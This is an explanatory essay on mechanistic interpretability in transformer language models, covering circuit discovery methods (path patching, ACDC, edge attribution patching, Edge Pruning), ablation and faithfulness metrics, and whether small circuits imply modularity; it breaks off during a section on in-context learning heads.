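# What the size of circuits and attribution graphs shows about modularity in language models

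## Circuits, their size, and the argument from small circuits to modularity

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, step by step, what a trained neural network computes. Those who study language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text, spend much of their effort looking for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually report the circuit's size, as a number of parts or a share of the model, and how much of the behaviour it reproduces.

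Many people read these figures as evidence about how language models work in general. If a small part of the model is enough for each behaviour, the model may be modular, with parts that are densely connected internally but only weakly connected to each other. That would make it easier to understand. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect the modules of a modular system one at a time and then combine the results. If the model is not modular, a good account of one behaviour may do little to explain another.

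### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP consists of many simple units called neurons. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied most, each token's vector has 768 numbers.

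Each component takes its input from the residual stream, a running total at its position, and adds its output to the same total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all earlier outputs, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

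Because the outputs add up, each component's input can be split into contributions from specific earlier components, and each contribution can be drawn as an edge. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers. Adding one node for the input and one for the logits makes 158 nodes. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses the same count. An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies. Each earlier component therefore has three edges to each head. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits, or 32,491 in all.

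So the graph is as dense as the order of the layers permits, and the architecture supplies no modules. Any modules must come from training, which determines how much the edges carry. Elhage and colleagues note that a head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. But the stream has limited dimensions for such separation. They estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

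### Features and superposition

Heads and neurons are the parts that engineers designed, and they may be the wrong parts to count. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because of superposition. If a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations, it can hold more features than it has neurons by making those directions nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but this does little harm if each feature is rarely active. A tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were usually present, and stored more as the features became rarer. The paper suggests that real networks may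 be noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones. If so, a computation that involves many neurons could involve only a few features.

To find features, researchers train a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, plus an error term for what the list doesn't capture. Attribution graphs use features of this kind as their units and map how they contributed to one output on one prompt.

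### Ablation

The standard test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see what the model can still do. Switching off a component is called ablation, and the experimenter has to replace the missing output with something. In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification.

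Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on an earlier component's usual output level. They then used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names, so an ablated head's output could still indicate that a name came next, but not which one. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, substitutes the component's output on one other input, typically a prompt with a detail changed so that a different answer is correct.

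This choice affects which parts belong in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a miniature transformer that researchers had compiled from a written program, so its true mechanism was known. The program computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include that connection under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but not under resample ablation, which leaves them unchanged. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A circuit for indirect object identification has to include the machinery that makes the model produce a name under zero ablation, whereas under mean ablation it only has to select which name. Published circuits may therefore be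 small partly because they leave out machinery that the ablation keeps running.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure it with a ratio that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, later took over for a benchmark of interpretability methods:

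f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a score for the behaviour, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong name by 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the fully ablated model and 3.3 in the circuit. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference in score between the full model and the fully ablated one.

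The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Models contain parts that lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can outscore the model. The circuit in the example would have a ratio of 1.1 if it scored 4.35 logits. The ratio also becomes erratic when the denominator is small. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which the model scored −0.04, compared with −0.16 on a corrupted version of the question. A circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of 2.15.

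Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use the word for two different aims. Some want a circuit that performs the task well, while others want one that behaves as the model does, including its mistakes and counterproductive parts. The second aim is the relevant one for an argument about how the model is organised, and under it a score above 1 is a failure to match the model.

The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads. On average, the full model preferred the correct name by 3.56 logits, and the circuit's preference was 0.46 logits smaller. Wang and colleagues report this as 87% of the model's performance, without subtracting a baseline. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit by ablating edges instead of whole nodes, the median score rose well above 100%.

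A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. They therefore add a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. For any set K of the circuit's parts, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave nearly the same score:

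|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C,

where F is the average logit difference. The worry was a practical one. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Random choices of K then produced only small gaps, but a search for the worst K still turned up gaps as large as 3.09 logits, nearly the whole effect. By its discoverers' own strictest test, the most famous circuit in the field is incomplete. Marks and colleagues use a simpler check: they ablate the circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task.

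Minimality, conversely, requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. Wang and colleagues count a head as necessary if removing it noticeably changes the score after some set of other heads has already been removed. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some effects were barely larger than that.

These criteria favour circuits of different sizes. The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, and only minimality rules it out. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the smallest subgraph that reproduces the behaviour would be enough, without backup heads. Wang and colleagues tested such a circuit with 13 heads and found it about as faithful as the full circuit of 26. The circuit for the same behaviour in the same model can therefore have 13 or 26 heads, depending on whether the backups are counted.

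### Units and denominators

Wang and colleagues report that their circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. They count pairs because a head may matter at one word of the sentence and not at others. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Neither figure includes the MLP layers, all of which the researchers left running. When they did knock out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

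Edge counts vary even more. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) counts each connection separately at every token position and adds connections between positions, so its graph grows with the length of the prompt. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) also works token by token, but its nodes are the states of a token at successive depths, and its edges are the operations that change those states. An attention head, which is usually a node, therefore appears as many edges instead.

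| Model | What an edge is | Edges in the full graph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | one component's output entering a later component, all positions together | 32,491 | Wu and Barez |
| Llama-3.2-1B | the same | 386,713 | Wu and Barez |
| GPT-2 small, name task | the same, at each position, plus links between positions | about 593,000 | Haklay and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, name task | the same, at each position, plus links between positions | about 25.7 million | Haklay and colleagues |
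| 32 layers of 32 heads, 100 tokens | one operation on a token's state, such as one head carrying information from one token to another | 5,022,103 | Kervadec and colleagues |

Llama-3-8B also has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the last two rows describe models of the same shape. The graph for the short sentences of the name task is still five times as large as the graph for a 100-token text, only because the definition of an edge differs. One per cent of the graph is 325 edges in the first row and about 50,000 in the last.

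The size of a circuit also depends on whether its nodes are neurons or features. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 dictionary features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They warn that the comparison is not quite fair, because a single error term stands for everything the dictionary missed at that place in the model. The number of possible nodes also differs, because their dictionaries have 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

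Mueller and colleagues propose a weighted edge count for comparing the sizes of circuits made of different units. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of a component's d neurons counts as including 1/d of that component's edges. Circuits made of whole nodes do badly on this measure because each node brings in many edges that the behaviour may not need. The measure allows comparison within one model, but it does not show which units are the natural ones.

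### Sparse is not the same as separable

People who discuss small circuits tend to conflate sparsity with separability. Computation is sparse if few units matter for a given output, and separable if different behaviours use largely different units that interact little.

The size of a network's circuits does not determine whether they are separable. Suppose ten tasks in a network of 1,000 units all run on the same 50 units, and the other 950 do nothing for any of them. The computation is sparse because each circuit uses only 5% of the network, but it is not separable at all, because damage to the circuit for one task damages the other nine. If the network instead had two tasks that each needed their own 500 units, one could study or remove either without affecting the other. The computation would then be separable but not sparse, because each circuit would take up half the network, which is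 enormous by the standards of the field.

If ten behaviours use entirely different units, their circuits cannot average more than 10% of the network, and for a thousand behaviours the limit is 0.1%. A model that handles many behaviours in separate places must therefore use small circuits on average. But small circuits are not necessarily separate, because they can share units. Ten circuits of 50 units may cover 500 units in total or only 50, and measuring the size of one circuit does not show which.

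There is evidence for the shared case. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. They found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit.

### Measuring modularity directly

Researchers can also look for modules without finding circuits. Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge, and use an algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 groups. For each group, they divide the weight of the edges leaving it by the total weight of the edges attached to its neurons. The sum of these ratios is the n-cut, and a low n-cut means that little of the weight connects different groups. Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some degree, so they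 also randomly shuffle the weights within each layer and check whether the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled copies.

Comparing networks with shuffled versions of themselves gave mixed results on image classifiers. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, clustered better than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. A mid-sized network trained on smaller pictures typically did not cluster better than its shuffled versions unless the training combined pruning (deleting weak weights) with dropout (switching off random units). In another experiment, small networks were given two images side by side. Relative to their shuffled versions, they clustered better when the two halves called for separate processing than when both halves showed the same class of object. This is some reason to think that clusters in the weights reflect independent subtasks.

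*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups units by functional similarity and scores the grouping with Q, the standard modularity score in network science, which compares the strength of connections within groups with what random connections would give. The paper also warns that modularity in this graph-theoretic sense differs in important ways from what engineers mean by modularity. For language models, *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applies the same kind of score to the functional connectivity of attention heads and uses randomly rewired graphs as a control.

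In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) uses only the weights of language models. For each pair of components, he computes how well the directions one writes to line up with the directions the other reads from, and compares the result with an exact chance level. The heads of GPT-2 small fall into communities. Ablating one community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in its context, so this community clearly has a function. But it also contains two of the three main name-copying heads from the circuit for indirect object identification, which is a reason not to equate a community with a behaviour. Wang notes that the map shows which channels the weights permit, not which ones a given prompt uses.

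### The argument from small circuits

Circuits start from the other end, with behaviour. The argument that leads from them to modularity is indirect, and its proponents seldom write it out in full. It needs four premises:

1. A small circuit reproduces the behaviour.
2. What the circuit leaves out does not matter.
3. The model really uses that circuit when nobody is ablating anything.
4. Circuits for different behaviours are distinct.

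If all four premises hold across a wide range of behaviours, the model has parts that one can study in isolation. The premises about a single behaviour, from the circuit reproducing it to the model actually using that circuit, together amount to the claim that computation is sparse. Kervadec and colleagues describe establishing sparsity as a prerequisite for circuit analysis. Only the premise that circuits are distinct concerns whether the parts are separable.

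Each premise can be false even if the ones before it are true. A circuit may recover 87% of the preference for one name over another and still fail to reproduce the model's other predictions, which is why Kervadec and colleagues compare the probabilities of every possible next token. The remaining 13% may be noise, or it may consist of many contributions that are negligible individually but that the model relies on collectively.

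It is harder to check whether the model really uses the circuit, because the test is run on a damaged model. With 32,491 edges to choose from, a search may find a subgraph that gives the right answers by a mechanism the intact model does not use. Khadka uses two controls to guard against this. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random subgraph of the same size should fail to produce it. The circuits in *MechRL* pass both, but the random control is weak, because a subgraph that an algorithm has selected for its score will nearly always beat a random one.

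Researchers disagree about which premises hold. Those who think behaviours run on small circuits rely mainly on cases where such circuits have reproduced the behaviour. Those who think computation is spread over many weak components deny that what these circuits leave out is negligible, and some doubt that the model uses the circuits that pruning finds. Others think the answer varies because sparsity depends on the choice of units and on the training. On this view, the same model might need thousands of neurons for a behaviour but only dozens of features, and a model trained to have few connections might satisfy premises that an ordinary model does not.

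## The case that behaviours run on small circuits

Researchers who hold that behaviours run on small circuits compare a chosen set of edges with a random set of the same size. Suppose that 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small, about 325, are enough for the model to finish a sentence with the right name, while 325 random edges achieve nothing. If every edge contributed equally, no set of 325 could do much, and it would hardly matter which ones an experimenter kept. Since one particular set produces nearly all of the behaviour, they conclude that the behaviour must be located there. They don't need to understand what the circuit does, so they can repeat the comparison for any behaviour they can score automatically.

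The evidence began with a circuit that five researchers traced by hand in 2022, and it now includes automated searches in models with more than ten billion parameters.

### Tracing one circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect object identification by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran GPT-2 small on a sentence but replaced what one head sent along a chosen path with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name dropped, the path had carried information the model needed. They first tested the direct path from each head to the logits, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then looked for the heads that those heads depended on, and repeated this step towards the input.

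The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", several heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the three name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

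Wang and colleagues checked these roles one by one. They simulated what each name mover head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They added a sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away, so both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%. This is better evidence than the 87% score because it comes from the intact model. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without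 knowing the circuit.

### ACDC

Tracing a circuit this way takes a great deal of manual inspection. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the part of the work that decides which edges to keep. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), needs a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour and a corrupted version of each prompt that does not. It then proceeds as follows:

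1. Start with the full graph, and record what every edge carries on the corrupted prompts.
2. Begin at the output node and take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with the recorded corrupted value.
3. Compare the next-token probabilities with those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. If cutting the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
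4. Move on to the node before, and repeat until the search reaches the input.

ACDC produces a smaller circuit when its threshold is higher. Conmy and colleagues tested it on behaviours whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. In one of them, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On the name task, one run kept only heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, which has 1,041 edges by Conmy and colleagues' count.

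The algorithm's result can depend on settings such as the order in which it tries the edges, and it did badly on some tasks with some scores. It also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. The name circuit includes two such heads, and ACDC recovered them only with very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues add that the hand-made circuits are an unreliable standard because they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

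### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tries, which is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the importance of all edges at once. Let e be the vector that an edge carries and L the score for the behaviour. The effect of corrupting the edge is then approximately

L(edge corrupted) − L(clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

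The first factor is how much the edge's content changes between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. The second is the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that content. If an edge carried a single number that fell from 2.0 to 0.5, and the score rose by 0.4 for each unit increase in that number, the estimate would be −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. One run on each prompt gives the first factor for every edge, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Edge attribution patching then ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top k.

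The estimate assumes that the score responds linearly, which it often doesn't. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates matched the measured effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Even so, the method agreed with the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough ranking seems to be enough to find many of the edges that researchers had picked.

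### Edge Pruning

Both methods judge edges one at a time, so they can miss edges that matter only in combination. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), treats the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge from component j to component i gets a mask z between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

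Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ]

where yⱼ is the output of component j on the actual prompt and ỹⱼ its output on the corrupted one. A mask of 1 leaves the edge alone, a mask of 0 cuts it, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes more and more of them towards 0. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into a plain yes or no. A second set of masks can remove whole nodes, without which the search struggled to reach very small circuits.

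Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the name task, using 200 training sentences and keeping about 3.4% of the edges. They measured faithfulness on separate test sentences, so a circuit could not score well just by fitting the sentences used to find it. Edge Pruning had a divergence of 0.25 and took 46 minutes. ACDC had a divergence of 0.92 and took more than five hours, while edge attribution patching had a divergence of 3.47 but took only 21 seconds. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits in two miniature transformers compiled from programs.

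In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that edge attribution patching, a fast way to rank edges, dropped some of the S-inhibition heads on the name task when it kept few edges. These heads work by influencing other heads, and they score low individually. Gu and colleagues then used attribution only to discard the least promising edges, and applied Edge Pruning to the rest. This kept all four S-inhibition heads and took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone.

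These comparisons imply that the size of a published circuit depends partly on how good the search was. With a larger set of sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. Selecting edges better from the same importance scores helps less. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact method that maximises the edges' total score. The totals rose significantly, but the circuits became only slightly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. For the name task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges switched between helpful and harmful across ten resamplings of the data.

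A proponent can regard each published size as an upper limit, since a stronger optimiser might find a smaller circuit that passes the same test. But a stronger optimiser is also more likely to find a circuit that the intact model doesn't use.

### CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code that is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions with three to six truth values, such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One version of the prompt contained instructions, and the other contained three worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues generated 3,840 expressions to find the circuits and 3,070 to test them.

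The full graph has 3,872,820 edges. The circuit for the instruction prompt kept 1,041 of them and the circuit for worked examples 1,464, so both searches removed more than 99.96%. With instructions, the circuit answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples, the figures were 87.25% and 89.25%. The circuits matched the full model less closely on individual answers than on overall accuracy, giving the same answer only 90% and 91.25% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the circuit must have been right where the full model was wrong, or accuracy would have fallen further.

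The circuit for prompts with instructions and the circuit for prompts with examples share 653 edges, whereas random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Using only the shared edges, the model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly with instructions and 68.25% with examples. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model relies largely on the same mechanism for both prompts, though the remaining gap in accuracy shows that each prompt also needs edges outside the shared set.

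The number of edges in these circuits is better evidence for the small-circuit view than the tiny percentages are. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of components, so CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. A circuit of constant size therefore takes up a smaller share of a larger model. The instruction circuit has exactly as many edges as the hand-made name circuit, which takes up 3.2% of GPT-2 small, so the much larger model did a somewhat harder task with about a thousand edges.

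### Models as judges

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a wider range of models and tasks. They studied language models that grade texts, now a common way to evaluate the output of other models. They used two sizes of Gemma-3, two of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were to judge how grammatical a sentence is, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how good a chatbot's answer is, and how positive a Yelp review is.

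Feldhus and colleagues built between 100 and 500 pairs of prompts per task. Every prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens but different correct ratings. The score was the expected rating, which is the average of the five ratings weighted by the probability the model gives to each. They ranked edges with a form of edge attribution patching that treats each token position separately. Then they ran the model on the corrupted prompt in each pair, restored the top-ranked edges to their values from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the difference in expected rating this recovered.

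In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, restoring 100 of about 1.46 million candidate edges recovered 95% of it. Restoring randomly chosen edges recovered almost nothing in any combination. There were four exceptions. In Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero for chatbot answers and Yelp reviews. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery rose slowly for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it peaked at about 40% for Yelp reviews. These figures are medians over the pairs, so up to half of the pairs in each combination may have recovered less.

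The most extreme result is that five edges sufficed for Gemma-3-27B to rate chatbot answers. This shows that the rating reaches the output through a few edges, which is a weaker claim than that a small circuit computes it. The five edges probably don't compute the rating on their own, because their restored values came from a run in which the whole network had processed the clean prompt. A late edge could therefore carry a rating that thousands of earlier edges had helped to form. Feldhus and colleagues themselves attribute the result to a few edges deep in the network.

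A second experiment in the study partly addresses this. Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for ratings and another for yes-or-no verdicts on the same texts, and treated what the two shared as the core of the judging process. When they zeroed the components in this core, ratings collapsed. In four of the five models, this damaged factual knowledge less than zeroing equally many random components did, in all but one test. In Qwen2.5-14B the core was just two MLP layers. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 88% to 85%, while random ablations lowered it to 63% on average. But there were only three random draws, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so some random pairs of layers must have been nearly harmless too. In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, zeroing the core lowered accuracy from 79% to 18%, while random ablations lowered it to 56%.

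### Animacy

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit behind a less clear-cut ability, predicting whether a person or a thing comes next. "The victim was examined by the" is likely to continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing or event. They generated 20,000 such pairs, which differ only in the verb, and kept 9,532 after removing implausible sentences and words that the models split into several tokens. Their score is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of about as many nouns for things.

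GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B each got between 45% and 50% of the pairs right, where guessing would give 25%. Punzo and colleagues studied only the pairs that a model got right. They used 500 clear-cut pairs to find the model's circuit and the rest, about 4,000, to test the circuit. They ranked the edges with a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input, which reduces the error from the straight-line assumption. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

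That circuit made up 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Punzo and colleagues describe these circuits as larger and more distributed than those for other tasks. Random circuits of the same sizes had a faithfulness of about zero. Searches with three different sets of examples found nearly the same edges.

Punzo and colleagues found that ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to less than 0.06 in every model. Of the other sets of 20 they tried from the top 200, the most damaging left faithfulness at 0.58. They counted one component's edges into another's query, key and value as a single connection, so the 20 highest-ranked connections stand for 22 to 36 edges, depending on the model. To look for a substitute, they deleted these connections and ran the search again on the rest. The best circuit had a faithfulness of 0.016 in Qwen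 3 and 0.056 in Gemma 3, with the other two models in between.

Proponents can take this as a sign that the behaviour depends on one compact core, with no spare mechanism like the backup heads in the name task. But the search for a substitute adds little to the evidence from the ablation. Without the 20 connections, the rest of the network scores between 0.014 and 0.056, so a search within it was very unlikely to find a good circuit.

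The small number of indispensable connections may also have a simpler explanation. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, where information about the verb enters. If the ablation replaces that information with information about the other verb, the model will respond to the other verb, whether the later computation is compact or spread out. The share of edges needed to reproduce the behaviour, 7% to 13%, is a better guide to how concentrated the computation is. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could miss a spread-out backup mechanism.

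### What a random circuit can rule out

Random circuits scored near zero in both studies, and proponents cite this as proof that location matters. The scores do rule out one problem, that the test is too easy. If ablation left so much of the model running that almost any subgraph could pass, random circuits would pass too.

But a random circuit would fail even if the computation were spread evenly across all edges. If 1.46 million edges each carried an equal share of the information, 200 of them would carry 0.014% of it. The evidence against an even spread is the high score of the selected edges. Comparing those edges with a random set also can't show whether they are special or just one of many sets that a search could have found.

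Two studies used stricter controls. Punzo and colleagues compared their top 20 connections with other highly ranked ones, which is a much harder test than comparing them with random connections. Conmy and colleagues ran their search methods on a network they had reset to remove the trained ability. All the methods matched the trained network's predictions better than the reset network's, so they were detecting something learned in training. But two older pruning methods could also partly fit the reset network, which Conmy and colleagues take as a sign that these methods are prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

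### What proponents conclude

| Behaviour | Model | Edges in circuit | Share of graph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | 1,041 | 3.2% | Conmy and colleagues, for the hand-made circuit |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 68 | 0.2% | Conmy and colleagues |
| Evaluating logic, with instructions | CodeLlama-13B | 1,041 | 0.03% | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Evaluating logic, with worked examples | CodeLlama-13B | 1,464 | 0.04% | Bhaskar and colleagues |
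| Rating grammar | Gemma-3-12B | 100 (counted by token position) | 0.007% | Feldhus and colleagues |
| Expecting a person or a thing | GPT-2 small | 1,342 (merged) | about 12% | Punzo and colleagues |
| Expecting a person or a thing | Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 (merged) | 1.74% | Punzo and colleagues |

Proponents infer from such results that a model's behaviours have locations that researchers can find, even in large models. Wang and colleagues saw their circuit as evidence that large models can be understood mechanistically. Feldhus and colleagues go further and describe the core of the judge circuit as a specialised subsystem in four of their five models. Punzo and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the behaviour they studied has a location, but that they have found a circuit for animacy and not the only one.

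The counts support the claim that a small part of the network can be enough for a behaviour, but not that it always is. In GPT-2 small, the share of the network ranges from 0.2% for a task with a clear rule to about 12% for animacy, which depends on the meaning of words. Differences in the studies' methods and standards of faithfulness explain some of this range. But if behaviours like animacy are more typical of what language models do, the well-known small circuits are unrepresentative.

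### The limits they accept

Researchers deliberately choose narrow tasks. Conmy and colleagues recommend a clearly defined behaviour because a vague one would yield a mixture of circuits, and they consider explaining a language model's behaviour on all text intractable for now. Circuits found this way may not generalise far. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the kind of noun expected, the full models were still right in 84% to 94% of cases, but the original circuits were right in only 5% to 52%.

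Using pairs of contrasting prompts narrows the result further, because the ablation leaves intact whatever the model does in the same way for both prompts. For "examined by the" and "blinded by the", this includes working out that a noun should come next.

Most scores also cover only a few possible answers. The score for the name task covers two names, and the one for the judges covers five ratings. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens, most of which the score doesn't cover. The animacy score covers more than 800 nouns, but only as two averages. ACDC and Edge Pruning can avoid this problem by using the KL divergence over the entire vocabulary, but still only for the chosen task's prompts.

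## The case that computation is spread over many weak components

A search for a small circuit discards every part whose removal barely changes the score. Researchers who think computation is spread over many weak components object to this step. They believe a language model typically produces a behaviour by adding up small contributions from many units. Because the model depends on these combined contributions, even though it can lose any one unit, a short list of important parts misdescribes how it works. Some base this view on estimates of how much of the network is needed to reproduce a model's whole next-token distribution. The most detailed case for it comes from an attempt to trace one behaviour through individual attention heads.

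### Ninety readers

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how a language model picks up a labelling rule from its prompt. Each prompt lists short sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The prompt ends with an unlabelled sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. It can't have memorised the answer, because the labels are arbitrary.

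The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. This difference is called the margin and is measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). At a margin of 0.69 nats, the right label is twice as likely as the wrong one. Gao and Gao worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads in 36 layers, and repeated much of the study on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

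Gao and Gao describe the mechanism as a lookup table that the model builds inside the prompt. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label. At the final arrow, two heads supply the class of the new sentence. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them, and heads in the last six layers turn the result into logits. Two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against whichever label came last, offsetting the readers' bias toward recent examples.

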